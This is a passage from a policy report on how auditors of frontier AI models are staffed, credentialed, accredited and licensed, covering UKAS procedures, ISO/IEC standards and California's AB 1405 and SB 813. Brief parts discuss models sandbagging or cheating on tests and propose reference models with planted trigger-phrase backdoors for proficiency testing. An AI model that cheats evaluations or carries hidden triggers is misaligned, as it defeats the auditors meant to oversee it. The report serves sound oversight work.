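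Specialists also need to recognise when they have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release but got four. AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio was right to narrow its assessment and disclose the shortfall, because rushing through the original scope would have given readers less warning of the evaluation's limits.

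An audit might need expertise in fields other than biology. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines for policymakers from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, mention cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety. No audit firm can keep full-time experts in all of these, so firms need to know which outside experts to call.

### Sampling, interviews and a signed opinion

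Audit method is the skill that evaluation organisations are most likely to lack. It begins with deciding how many records to read. Suppose a developer skipped a required safety check in 5% of its decisions. An auditor who reads 20 records chosen at random has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no lapse. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor must read 59, assuming the archive is large and complete.

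The company's archive may well be incomplete. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), developers often treat documentation as slow and optional because they work on several projects at once. A competent auditor reports missing records as a finding rather than replacing them with records that are easier to get, because the substitutes would make the company look better than it is.

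Auditors use interviews to find out whether people follow the written policy. They might ask an engineer and a manager separately how the last release decision was made, then compare both accounts with the log. Under the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines, auditors should also examine incentives inside the company. If a manager's bonus depends on the launch date, for instance, the auditor should look closely at the checks that manager approved.

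Auditors' most common failure is probably confirming that a procedure exists without asking whether it works. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some requirements of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, with either very little work or an enormous amount.

At the end of the audit, the lead auditor signs an opinion that states what the team examined, how confident it is and what the developer withheld. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors should also disclose limits on their own freedom. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text, but that their review had not changed METR's conclusions. It also said that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal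 oversight.

A practical examination could use a simulated company with several hundred records, a few planted lapses and actors playing the staff. Candidates would plan a sample, conduct interviews and write an opinion. If competent candidates often reached opposite opinions on the same evidence, that would show the audit criteria were too vague.

### A model team for one AAL-2 audit

The middle staffing case allows 24 person-months for a yearly audit. The split of that time across the team below is an assumption, based on an audit that takes about four months and covers cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

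| Role | People | Person-months | Main work | Can the lead firm subcontract it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | 1 | 4 | Scope, main judgements and signed opinion | No |
| Governance auditor | 1 | 3 | Records, interviews, practice compared with policy | Better not |
| AI safety researcher | 1 | 4 | Threat models, safety cases, signs of sandbagging | Better not |
| Evaluation engineers | 2 | 6 | Repeating some of the developer's tests, adding new ones, checking that the tested model is the one in use | In part |
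| Security specialists | 2 | 3 | Protection of the weights; tests of hacking ability | Yes |
| Biosecurity specialist | 1 | 1 | Biological risk | Yes |
| Statistician | 1 | 1 | Samples, scoring rules and uncertainty | Yes |
| Lawyer | 1 | 1 | Turning legal duties into things the team can check | Yes |
| Quality reviewer | 1 | 1 | Challenging the draft opinion | Yes, if they had no other part in the audit |
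| **Total** | **11** | **24** | | |

Five core people do 17 of the 24 person-months, and five specialists do another six.

Persuading a developer to give eleven auditors access to its confidential material may be harder than paying them. Anthropic shares such material with only six named METR employees. The developer could give each specialist only the information their task requires. A biosecurity expert, for example, does not need to know how the company secures its weights, but the lead auditor would need to see everything.

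If the budget fell to 12 person-months, it would be better to leave out a whole risk and say so in the opinion than to halve every role, which would leave some specialists with too little time to be useful. The choice of team also depends on the law. On the narrow reading of the Illinois Act, under which an auditor mainly checks that a company followed its own framework, a second governance auditor would be more useful than a second engineer.

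### What the lead auditor must understand personally

The lead auditor needs to understand how each specialist reached a conclusion and how the conclusions affect one another, but does not need to write test software. For example, the biosecurity specialist may report that a filter reliably blocks a model's dangerous knowledge, while the security specialist reports that a skilled intruder could copy the weights. A lead who puts these findings in separate chapters may not notice that the second undermines the first, because the intruder could run the copied model without the filter.

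The lead auditor must also personally understand which scoring rule the team used, how far its samples support a claim about the whole company, what would make the findings no longer valid and what the developer refused to provide. A regulator could test this by giving a candidate several specialist reports that conflict or are hard to combine and asking for a single opinion. The candidate would then defend that opinion aloud without the specialists' help.

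This would help to expose an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues worry about, in which the lead is a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They also favour requiring the lead to sign personally, because this has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead a reason to be careful, but only if the lead knows enough to recognise a bad conclusion.

### Routes into the work

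Most training now happens inside assurance firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which drew on research with the Alan Turing Institute into the skills of AI auditors, found that firms do this because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use. It also found no clear way into the job for newcomers. Governance auditors needed more skill in leadership and strategy, and technical assessors needed deeper knowledge of complex systems, which suggests that the two should train separately.

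BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance. People can also qualify as lead auditors for ISO 42001, according to an article by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. The UK government thought the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and noted that none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Such a certificate may help a governance auditor, but it is little evidence that someone can read a transcript or contain a cyber test.

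The UK has decided to develop the profession before it accredits firms. The government judged that assurance services were too new and varied to set general requirements for firms. It also considered certifying auditors' methods, but feared this would imply agreement on best practice where none exists. In June 2026 it launched a consortium led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. The consortium's first-year tasks include developing a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process.

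Professional certification will probably start with auditing, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. If the consortium keeps to its schedule, the framework will appear around the middle of 2027, about six months before the Illinois audit duty begins. It will cover AI assurance broadly, so frontier auditors will still need their own tests.

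Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates, which fit this work more closely. Beyond the basic tier, specialists could earn endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned), information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help to train them. Groves and colleagues also recommend certificates with separate tracks, and one of their interviewees suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. Separate tracks would let a biologist work on an audit for a month without passing a software engineering exam.

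Universities could supply people quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. They could fill the short roles in the model team, such as statistician or biosecurity specialist. Fewer could lead a four-month audit while teaching, and those with research funding from a developer would have a conflict of interest.

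Former employees of a developer know where problems are likely to be and which records would show them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead the audit. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. The ban on shares may exclude some good candidates for a while, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

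Secondments are riskier because a developer's employee who joins an auditor for six months expects to go back. They can't credibly audit their own employer, and a rival wouldn't want them to see its secrets. Seconded staff could still teach auditors, build tools and write practice cases without taking part in an audit.

All of these routes eventually depend on supervised practice, which is limited by the number of audits. If each of the five to eight Illinois audits took on two trainees, the state's regime would train 10 to 16 people a year. The core teams for those audits have 25 to 40 people in total, so training that many more would take about two and a half years. Developers would also have to agree to give the trainees access.

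### Whether credentials would come too early

Introducing formal credentials before the methods are ready could do harm. Candidates preparing for an examination written in early 2026 might have learned to count every cheat as a failure and report one number, which would look like poor practice after GPT-5.6 Sol. Groves and colleagues heard several versions of this worry. One was that credentials can take so long to develop that the systems have changed by the time anyone earns one. Another was that a syllabus general enough to last may be too vague to show competence.

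Credentials could also keep out the people audits most need. Some interviewees thought experienced evaluators had little reason to get another certificate, and requiring practical experience of audits would exclude people who have never had the chance to do one. If the best evaluators didn't get certified, a certificate might even become a sign of inexperience.

But Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that, without a common standard, competing organisations might offer ever cheaper and quicker certificates. They wanted policymakers to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. Without these, a developer can choose an auditor who earned a certificate in a weekend, and outsiders may not be able to tell that auditor from a better-trained one.

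The objection is stronger against credentials that prescribe a method or require a particular course than against a practical test that anyone may take, even without a degree or a previous job in auditing. A candidate who finds where a model cheated in a set of transcripts has shown a useful skill, whatever method they used and wherever they learned it. The examiner can replace the transcripts when models change, and the credential can expire after a year or two.

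A cautious regime would at first require examinations only for the four core roles: lead auditor, governance auditor, AI safety researcher and evaluation engineer. The lead auditor could bring in uncredentialed specialists for defined tasks, and the report would name them and explain why they were chosen. The lead might choose badly, but that risk seems better than excluding the best available biologist from an audit of biological risk because she has not taken an examination.

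Renewing the tests would regularly take time from experts who are already scarce. If two experts each spent a month a year on each of the five skill tests, the total would be ten person-months a year, less than half of what one model audit takes. Finding a neutral examiner may be harder. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify the profession, many interviewees suggested their own organisation. The interviewees generally agreed that a government or national accreditation scheme should support whoever does it.

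## Accrediting an audit organisation under international standards

Many countries already have a national accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS, that examines laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in fields from soil analysis to the transport of dangerous goods.

An evaluator could apply to an accreditation body now, without waiting for the new "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. But its work would have to fit standards that mostly date from before frontier AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish these standards jointly, and each standard covers a different activity.

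| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they might do in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess the auditors |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 | Certifiers of management systems | Certify that a developer manages AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measure how often a model completes hacking tasks |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine how a developer stores its model weights and judge whether that is adequate |
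| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify that one version of a product meets published requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that check claims | Confirm that a developer ran the tests it describes |

An AAL-2 audit combines several of these activities. An audit firm could hold more than one accreditation, or hold one and hire an accredited laboratory for the model tests.

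### A 30-person evaluator applies

A nonprofit with 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities might seek accreditation. According to UKAS's *Prepare for application*, it must first identify which standard applies to its work and define its scope, the list of activities the accreditation will cover. Because it runs tests, it would choose ISO/IEC 17025.

The evaluator names two tests in its scope, because a scope such as "evaluation of frontier AI risk" would be too vague for an assessor to check. One test measures how often a model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks in a sealed environment. In the other, experts grade how much a model's answers help with a set of biological problems. The evaluator leaves out loss of control for now because that field has no settled method to assess.

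A UKAS assessment manager then proposes a team and estimates how much work the assessment will take. A decision-maker reviews this plan, which UKAS says takes two to four weeks on average. Recruiting the team could be harder. When UKAS started to accredit certifiers of AI management systems, it formed a technical committee and contracted outside specialists. Most people who could judge a test of dangerous capabilities work for AI developers, government institutes or the applicant's competitors. The institutes are probably the best source, unless they also fund the applicant.

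Next, the assessors read the evaluator's manual and technical documents. For the hacking test, they would expect a written method, evidence that it measures what the evaluator claims, and an estimate of the uncertainty. They should also ask how the evaluator scores a model that cheats, and whether it set that rule before seeing the results. SADCAS, the accreditor for southern Africa, gives the assessors a month for the review and the applicant up to six months to fix what they find (*Accreditation Process Timelines*, 2024). An applicant unsure of its readiness can also pay for an informal visit, which normally takes one to four person-days, according to UKAS's *Pre-assessment*.

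The main assessment takes place at the evaluator's office. UKAS's *Accreditation Process Infographic* (2022) lists interviews, a detailed review of records and the witnessing of live work. Assessors might pick one finished report and trace it back to see who ran the test, which version of the model they used, and whether the stored transcripts give the published score. They might then check whether all the evaluator's work follows a single rule, such as who may start a hacking test.

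For the witnessed test, the staff could use a model whose weights are public. This would show whether they follow their method, but not how they cope when a developer limits their time and access. The accreditor would need the developer's permission to observe that. Certifiers face a harder version of this problem, because UKAS has to watch their whole evaluation at the client's site, according to UKAS's *Certification body small scope*. A developer that shares its secrets with six named evaluators may be reluctant to share them with the accreditor too. A regime could settle this in advance by requiring every audit contract to let the accreditor observe.

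The assessors will probably find faults, and UKAS's *Gain accreditation* gives applicants about 12 weeks to show that they have corrected them. An independent decision-maker within UKAS then rules on the application. If it accredits the evaluator, UKAS publishes a schedule of the tests that the accreditation covers. Assessors return after six months and then about once a year, with a full reassessment every fourth year.

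### How long it takes and what it costs

UKAS aims to arrange a first visit within about three months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. UKAS's *The purpose of accreditation webinar* (2021) put the time to reach a decision on an initial assessment at three to six months, including the time to resolve findings. A well-prepared applicant in an established field could therefore expect the whole process to take six to nine months.

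Accreditation takes longer in a new field. In September 2025, UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to finishing its pilot for AI management systems. One of them, ISOQAR, announced its accreditation six months later (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). Testing for dangerous capabilities would probably need its own pilot. If that pilot began in early 2027 and took a year, the first accreditations would come just as the Illinois audit duty begins.

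The table totals the fees in four UKAS worked examples at 2026–27 prices: *Certification body small scope*, *Testing laboratory small scope*, *Testing laboratory larger scope* and *Inspection body small scope*. The totals include the optional first visit but exclude value-added tax.

| UKAS's example | Up to accreditation | Each of three surveillance years | Reassessment | Total for the first cycle |
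|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory, small scope | £16,300 | £6,800 | £9,500 | £46,000 |
| Testing laboratory, larger scope | £24,900 | £8,800 | £15,700 | £67,000 |
| Inspection body, small scope | £17,100 | £7,000 | £9,000 | £47,000 |
| Certification body, small scope | £15,900 | £10,200 | £12,200 | £59,000 |

An AI evaluator would probably pay more than in these examples, which assume that UKAS does not need outside experts who charge more than £650 a day. The lowest salary in METR's March advertisement comes to about $1,300 per working day, well above that limit at recent exchange rates.

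Even so, fees are unlikely to decide whether the evaluator applies. At five times those in the small laboratory example, they would come to £230,000 over the cycle, still less than the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 engagement to cost. Staff time matters more. Having two of the 30 staff spend six months writing procedures and validating the tests would take 12 person-months, as much as a yearly audit in the low staffing case. A firm with thousands of employees can spare that time more easily, so accreditation may favour large firms over the specialists who know the most about models.

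### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

So far, accreditors have made most progress with AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's policies, risk assessments and controls for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025).

India's accreditation board reproduces many of the new requirements in a checklist for applicants, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs:

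- education or training equivalent to a university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

A lead auditor must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, under an experienced auditor of AI management systems. Few people had that experience when the standard was published, so information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

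These rules would admit a data protection specialist who has done AI-related work for a year but never tested a model, and exclude an engineer who has tested models for five years but has no audit days. That is reasonable for a management-system audit, which the engineer can still join as a technical expert accompanied by an auditor. However, an accredited certifier may have nobody who could run the model tests in an AAL-2 audit.

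Some other rules would suit frontier auditing well. A certifier may not do its clients' internal audits or advise them on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not outsource the certification audit to another firm, but it can contract individual auditors. Before the audit, it must ask what confidential material, such as source code or raw data, the client will withhold. If it can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must wait until the client grants access. Under this rule, an assessor offered terms as narrow as some of OpenAI's would have to decide before starting whether the access was sufficient.

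The insurance rule could also keep small firms out. A certifier needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its client's turnover, which for a frontier developer can be tens of billions of dollars. The cover is only for damage caused by mistakes in certification, but a 30-person certifier might still struggle to buy enough.

### Who has been accredited

The first accreditations went mostly to large certification companies. The British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification, already had Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when UKAS accredited it in November 2025, according to BSI (2025). It added accreditation from the US board ANAB the following March, according to BSI (2026). DEKRA (2025), a testing group based in Germany, announced its ANAB accreditation in November 2025. UKAS has since accredited LRQA, another company in its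 pilot.

UKAS said its accreditation of BSI confirmed that BSI met ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, UKAS now uses that standard together with ISO/IEC 42006, and the pilot is over but certifiers can still apply.

Individuals can now get an accredited credential too. In August 2026, UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify people as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, according to PECB (2026). But the certificate covers auditing management systems, so it has the same limits as the standard.

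### UKAS in the British roadmap

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government chose to develop the profession first, but it thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to raise the quality of assurance firms in the near term. It also warned that accreditation would not improve the market much soon, because the standards were too few and too narrow.

UKAS therefore continues to accredit certifiers where a usable standard exists, and helps to prepare for areas where none does as a founding member of the consortium that is developing the profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, among the other members. The National Physical Laboratory is also setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. The government has promised £11 million for new assurance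 methods, including some for highly capable AI. That money may do more for frontier auditing than another round of management-system accreditations, because an accreditor can only check how a laboratory uses a method once the method exists.

### BSI's three new schemes

BSI expanded its own services on 14 October 2026, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports. The three new schemes assess different things:

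| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Whether a high-risk system, such as one that recognises emotions, meets the EU AI Act | During the pilot, help in preparing for the formal assessment |
| Language model applications | Whether a finished product gives correct, relevant and non-toxic answers | An independent evaluation with suggested improvements |
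| Risk management | How well a company controls the risks of a particular product, model or system | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

In the biometric scheme, BSI cannot yet give formal certification under the AI Act, because that requires government designation as well as competence. BSI nevertheless lists "accredited conformity assessment" for biometric systems among its services, and a customer could easily miss the difference between the two.

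BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* is the scheme closest to an evaluation, but it covers ordinary quality and is aimed at organisations that have adapted a model for their own use. A bank could use it to find out whether its chatbot invents answers. As described, it would not show whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon or might resist its developer's control. The risk-management scheme could in principle cover a frontier model, and an auditor could use the resulting report as evidence, but the auditor would still have to test the model's dangerous abilities.

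### A certified company can have an unsafe model

When ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, BSI's Mark Thirlwell told City AM that AI auditing risked becoming a "wild west" of unchecked providers (*British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*). The problem is real, though BSI sells certification and so benefits from raising it. The standard helps customers choose a competent certifier, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

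Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of an organisation with excellent governance documents that still deploys a biased hiring model. A frontier developer could likewise have a thorough risk assessment process and still underestimate what its model can do. The rules in NABCB's checklist require the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. According to the checklist, a management-system audit is also not an audit of legal compliance, so a certificate would not satisfy the Illinois audit duty.

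A similar gap exists between ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. According to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), the Act expects providers of high-risk systems to verify and validate each system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company's processes and lets the company choose its controls. A separate European standard is meant to fill the gap, but it had not been published as of July.

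Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, would use ISAE 3000, an accountancy standard, for claims about how a system behaves. Under this standard, an independent practitioner compares a claim with suitable criteria and gives an opinion at one of two levels of assurance. The European Commission drew on it for audits of large online platforms. Brown thinks the auditors who did the first of those audits handled procedures well but struggled to assess how algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any technical criteria and each firm had to invent its own.

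That experience is a reason not to expect too much from any of these frameworks, including Brown's. ISAE 3000 provides a good form for an auditor's signed opinion, and ISO/IEC 17025 provides good practices for the laboratory tests behind it. But someone still has to decide what result would make a model acceptably safe. Common minimum conditions for evaluators, such as those in AEF-1, can improve the evidence but don't settle that question.

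### Methods that change faster than the scope

An AI evaluator may need a new method after a single model release, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed, whereas a laboratory that measures soil acidity can use the same one for years. If the evaluator's accreditation covers a fixed list of tests, each new test needs an extension of scope. UKAS's *Standard Terms of Business* requires a further application and a separate charge for each extension, starting with half a day's fee to estimate the work.

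Suppose the imagined evaluator designs a new hacking test for a model released in March and applies at once. UKAS might take a month to plan the assessment and another to carry it out. If the assessors find faults and the evaluator uses all 12 weeks to correct them, the decision would come in late July at the earliest. By then the developer in the earlier calendar would have given the model new tools and begun training a larger model.

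The evaluator could use the new test in the meantime, but would have to mark those results as outside its accreditation. A developer that disliked the results could point this out, which would give the evaluator a reason to keep using its old test, even if newer models had learned to cheat on it. The UK government had a similar worry about certifying the processes that auditors use, because a certificate is static and makes it harder for a firm to update its services.

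Accreditors in other fields handle this with flexible scope. The accreditor approves a field of work and the laboratory's procedure for adding new methods, and the laboratory can then add methods in that field without asking first. The evaluator's scope might be "ability of AI agents to complete hacking tasks in closed environments", with no list of tasks. A new hacking test would fall within it, but a test of biological knowledge would need an extension of scope.

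In return, the laboratory has to do more of the checking itself. Before the laboratory uses a new test, someone with the authority to reject the test should try it on models whose ability is already known, check for ways to cheat and record how much the score varies between runs. The laboratory would publish an up-to-date list of its methods, and assessors would examine a sample of the new ones at their next visit.

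Those visits are about a year apart, so a bad method could affect several audits before anyone outside the laboratory noticed. An accreditor could reduce this risk by asking for notice of each new method within a few days and reviewing the unusual ones immediately. It could also start every evaluator on a fixed scope and widen it once the evaluator has introduced a few methods without serious mistakes.

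### Testing the laboratories on a model with known flaws

Proficiency testing gives the accreditor evidence between visits. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories, which examine it independently, and then compares their results. Accreditors also assess the organisers under ISO/IEC 17043. UKAS (2026) accredited the British measurement company LGC under that standard in May, though not for AI.

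For AI evaluators, the sample would be a reference model with flaws planted by the organiser. It might answer biology questions incorrectly unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, or write insecure code for one particular customer. Some laboratories should also get a copy without these flaws, so that the organiser can count false alarms as well as missed flaws.

The number of flaws matters. Suppose a weak laboratory has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, a strong one has a 90% chance, and finding one flaw does not make it easier to find another.

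| Test | Weak laboratory passes | Strong laboratory passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flaws, at least 4 needed to pass | 34% | 92% |
| 20 flaws, at least 16 needed to pass | 5% | 96% |

A third of the weak laboratories would pass the short test. Twenty flaws in one model might interfere with one another, so the organiser would probably have to spread them over several models.

A different calculation suits tests that produce a score. Organisers in other fields often use z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z above 2 or below −2 is a warning, and one above 3 or below −3 is a failure. If the reference model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, σ is 5 percentage points and a laboratory reports 28%, then z is −2.4 and the laboratory gets a warning. It has probably failed to draw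 out the model's full ability.

Comparing laboratories' results with a reference value works less well for AI than for chemistry. A soil sample contains a definite amount of lead, but a model's measured ability can rise when someone finds a better prompt. The reference value for a model is therefore only the best result so far, and a laboratory that scores well above it may have found a better way to test the model. The organiser should read that laboratory's transcripts before treating the high score as an error.

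Proficiency tests would also be expensive to keep fair, because the organiser needs a new reference model once participants know the flaws in the old one. With only a handful of specialist evaluators, the average of their answers would be unreliable, so the organiser has to know the correct answers independently. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A laboratory that passes has shown basic competence, but could still miss a subtler problem in a real model.

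Even a basic test would help an accreditor decide how much freedom to give each laboratory. A laboratory that repeatedly finds the planted flaws could have a wide flexible scope, while one that misses them could lose the right to add methods by itself until it passes another round.

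## Licensing and registering auditors by law

An accreditor can find an auditor incompetent, but only a law can stop that auditor from selling audits or make a developer hire a better one. A legislature can require auditors to register or obtain a licence, or it can create a voluntary designation for those who pass a test and let others audit without it.

Suppose twelve firms want to audit frontier developers, each can do two audits a year, and only five would pass a serious test of competence. A register with no test lets all twelve work, so they can do 24 audits a year. But a developer that picks a firm at random has a 58% chance of getting an incompetent one, and a developer that wants a weak auditor can look for one. A designation keeps the capacity at 24 and lets customers identify the five competent firms if they want to. A licence that requires the test cuts the capacity to 10, enough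 to audit eight developers once a year but not enough to give each a second, independent audit.

The case for licensing assumes that the test separates good auditors from poor ones. If it doesn't, a licence would be worse than a register, because licensing would shut out some good auditors and approve some poor ones.

Requiring developers to have an audit is separate from regulating who may carry it out. Illinois has made audits compulsory without creating any official status for auditors, while California will ban unregistered auditors but does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

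### Private regulators with a public licence

Much of the thinking behind these laws comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argued that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. Under their proposal, a government sets an outcome, such as a limit on a risk. Private firms devise ways to achieve it, and the government licenses those with convincing methods as regulators. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fail to achieve the outcome.

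A private regulator would have more power than an auditor, because it would write the requirements and impose them on its clients, while an auditor only checks a company against criteria that someone else wrote. Competition is supposed to reward the firm that achieves the outcome at the lowest cost, but it could also reward the most lenient one.

Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted a version of this idea to legislators. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*, which analyses the California bill as of January 2026, lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom (2026) describes a market in which competing verifiers improve their own methods, follow the same public standard, and lose their licences if their work fails in practice.

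Early versions of SB 813 offered developers legal protection for hiring a verifier instead of requiring them to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim for damages. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators eventually dropped that too. Legal protection would have created demand for verifiers, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to choose the most lenient one.

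### California's register

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which now creates a voluntary designation. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

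The definition covers far more than frontier AI. A firm that checks a hiring tool against a California statute would probably have to register, as would one that checks whether OpenAI follows the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack might not have to, because it examines the model's abilities and not the controls around it. METR might have to register for its work inside a developer, depending on whether the contract mentions compliance.

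To register, an auditor files:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it does audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure and must update its entry within 90 days of a material change. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. The Act does not require the agency to judge whether the procedure is good. A customer who reads the entries closely may be able to tell a serious evaluator from a poor one, but both must display a registration number in their advertisements.

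The Act requires each audit team to collectively have the skills the audit needs, but the agency will probably learn that a team lacked them only if someone complains. However, the agency can adopt further professional standards by regulation, so registration requirements could become stricter without a new law.

Its independence rules are stricter than its entry rules. An auditor may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits, but may not have any other interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not audit its own work, so an organisation that helped a developer build its monitoring, as Goodfire is doing at OpenAI, probably could not audit that monitoring later. Nor may the auditor assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the developer in the previous 12 months.

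The rule on later employment is weaker. Drafts of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text only forbids individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. A lead auditor could therefore apply for a job with the developer within days of signing the report.

The report must describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety protocols and list what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. These are good requirements, especially the last, given how narrow some of OpenAI's terms are. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and the Act does not require either to publish it. The auditor must keep its records for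 ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct the work after an accident.

The Act treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if their reports address the required subjects and they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates complaints against them. This arrangement spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, but the board's experience is in accounting, so it may struggle to tell whether a firm tested a model properly.

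An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. The Act itself sets no fine. The agency can investigate only registered auditors, so the state would probably have to pursue an unregistered one under its general law against unlawful business practices.

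### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates an optional higher status for auditors, that of independent verification organisation (IVO). The same agency gives this status to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. An applicant submits its qualifications, the tests and metrics it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims.

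The agency has to write the detailed criteria, and the Act requires it to consider at least the applicant's ability to assess risk, its technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result. The agency also has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' advice is useful because they know which tests a model can cheat on, but IVOs will assess some of their employers.

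When it writes the procedure for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misstatements in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity requirement may be the hardest to apply. METR disclosed the theft of one of its keys in August, and a rule that punished every such lapse would discourage evaluators from disclosing them.

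Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. In the report, the IVO summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The report does not have to include audit findings, so legislators may not learn from it whether any developer is safe.

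The Act expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO or have an audit. All it offers them is one sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI systems, which makes the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the Act "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq reads this as a hint that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An audit report could help or hurt the developer in court. Suppose an auditor warns that a chatbot's filter fails in long conversations. If the developer fixes the filter and the chatbot later harms someone in another way, the report helps to show that the developer took care. If the developer ignores the warning and someone is harmed when the filter fails in a long conversation, the injured person's lawyer will want the jury to read the report. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to have no report.

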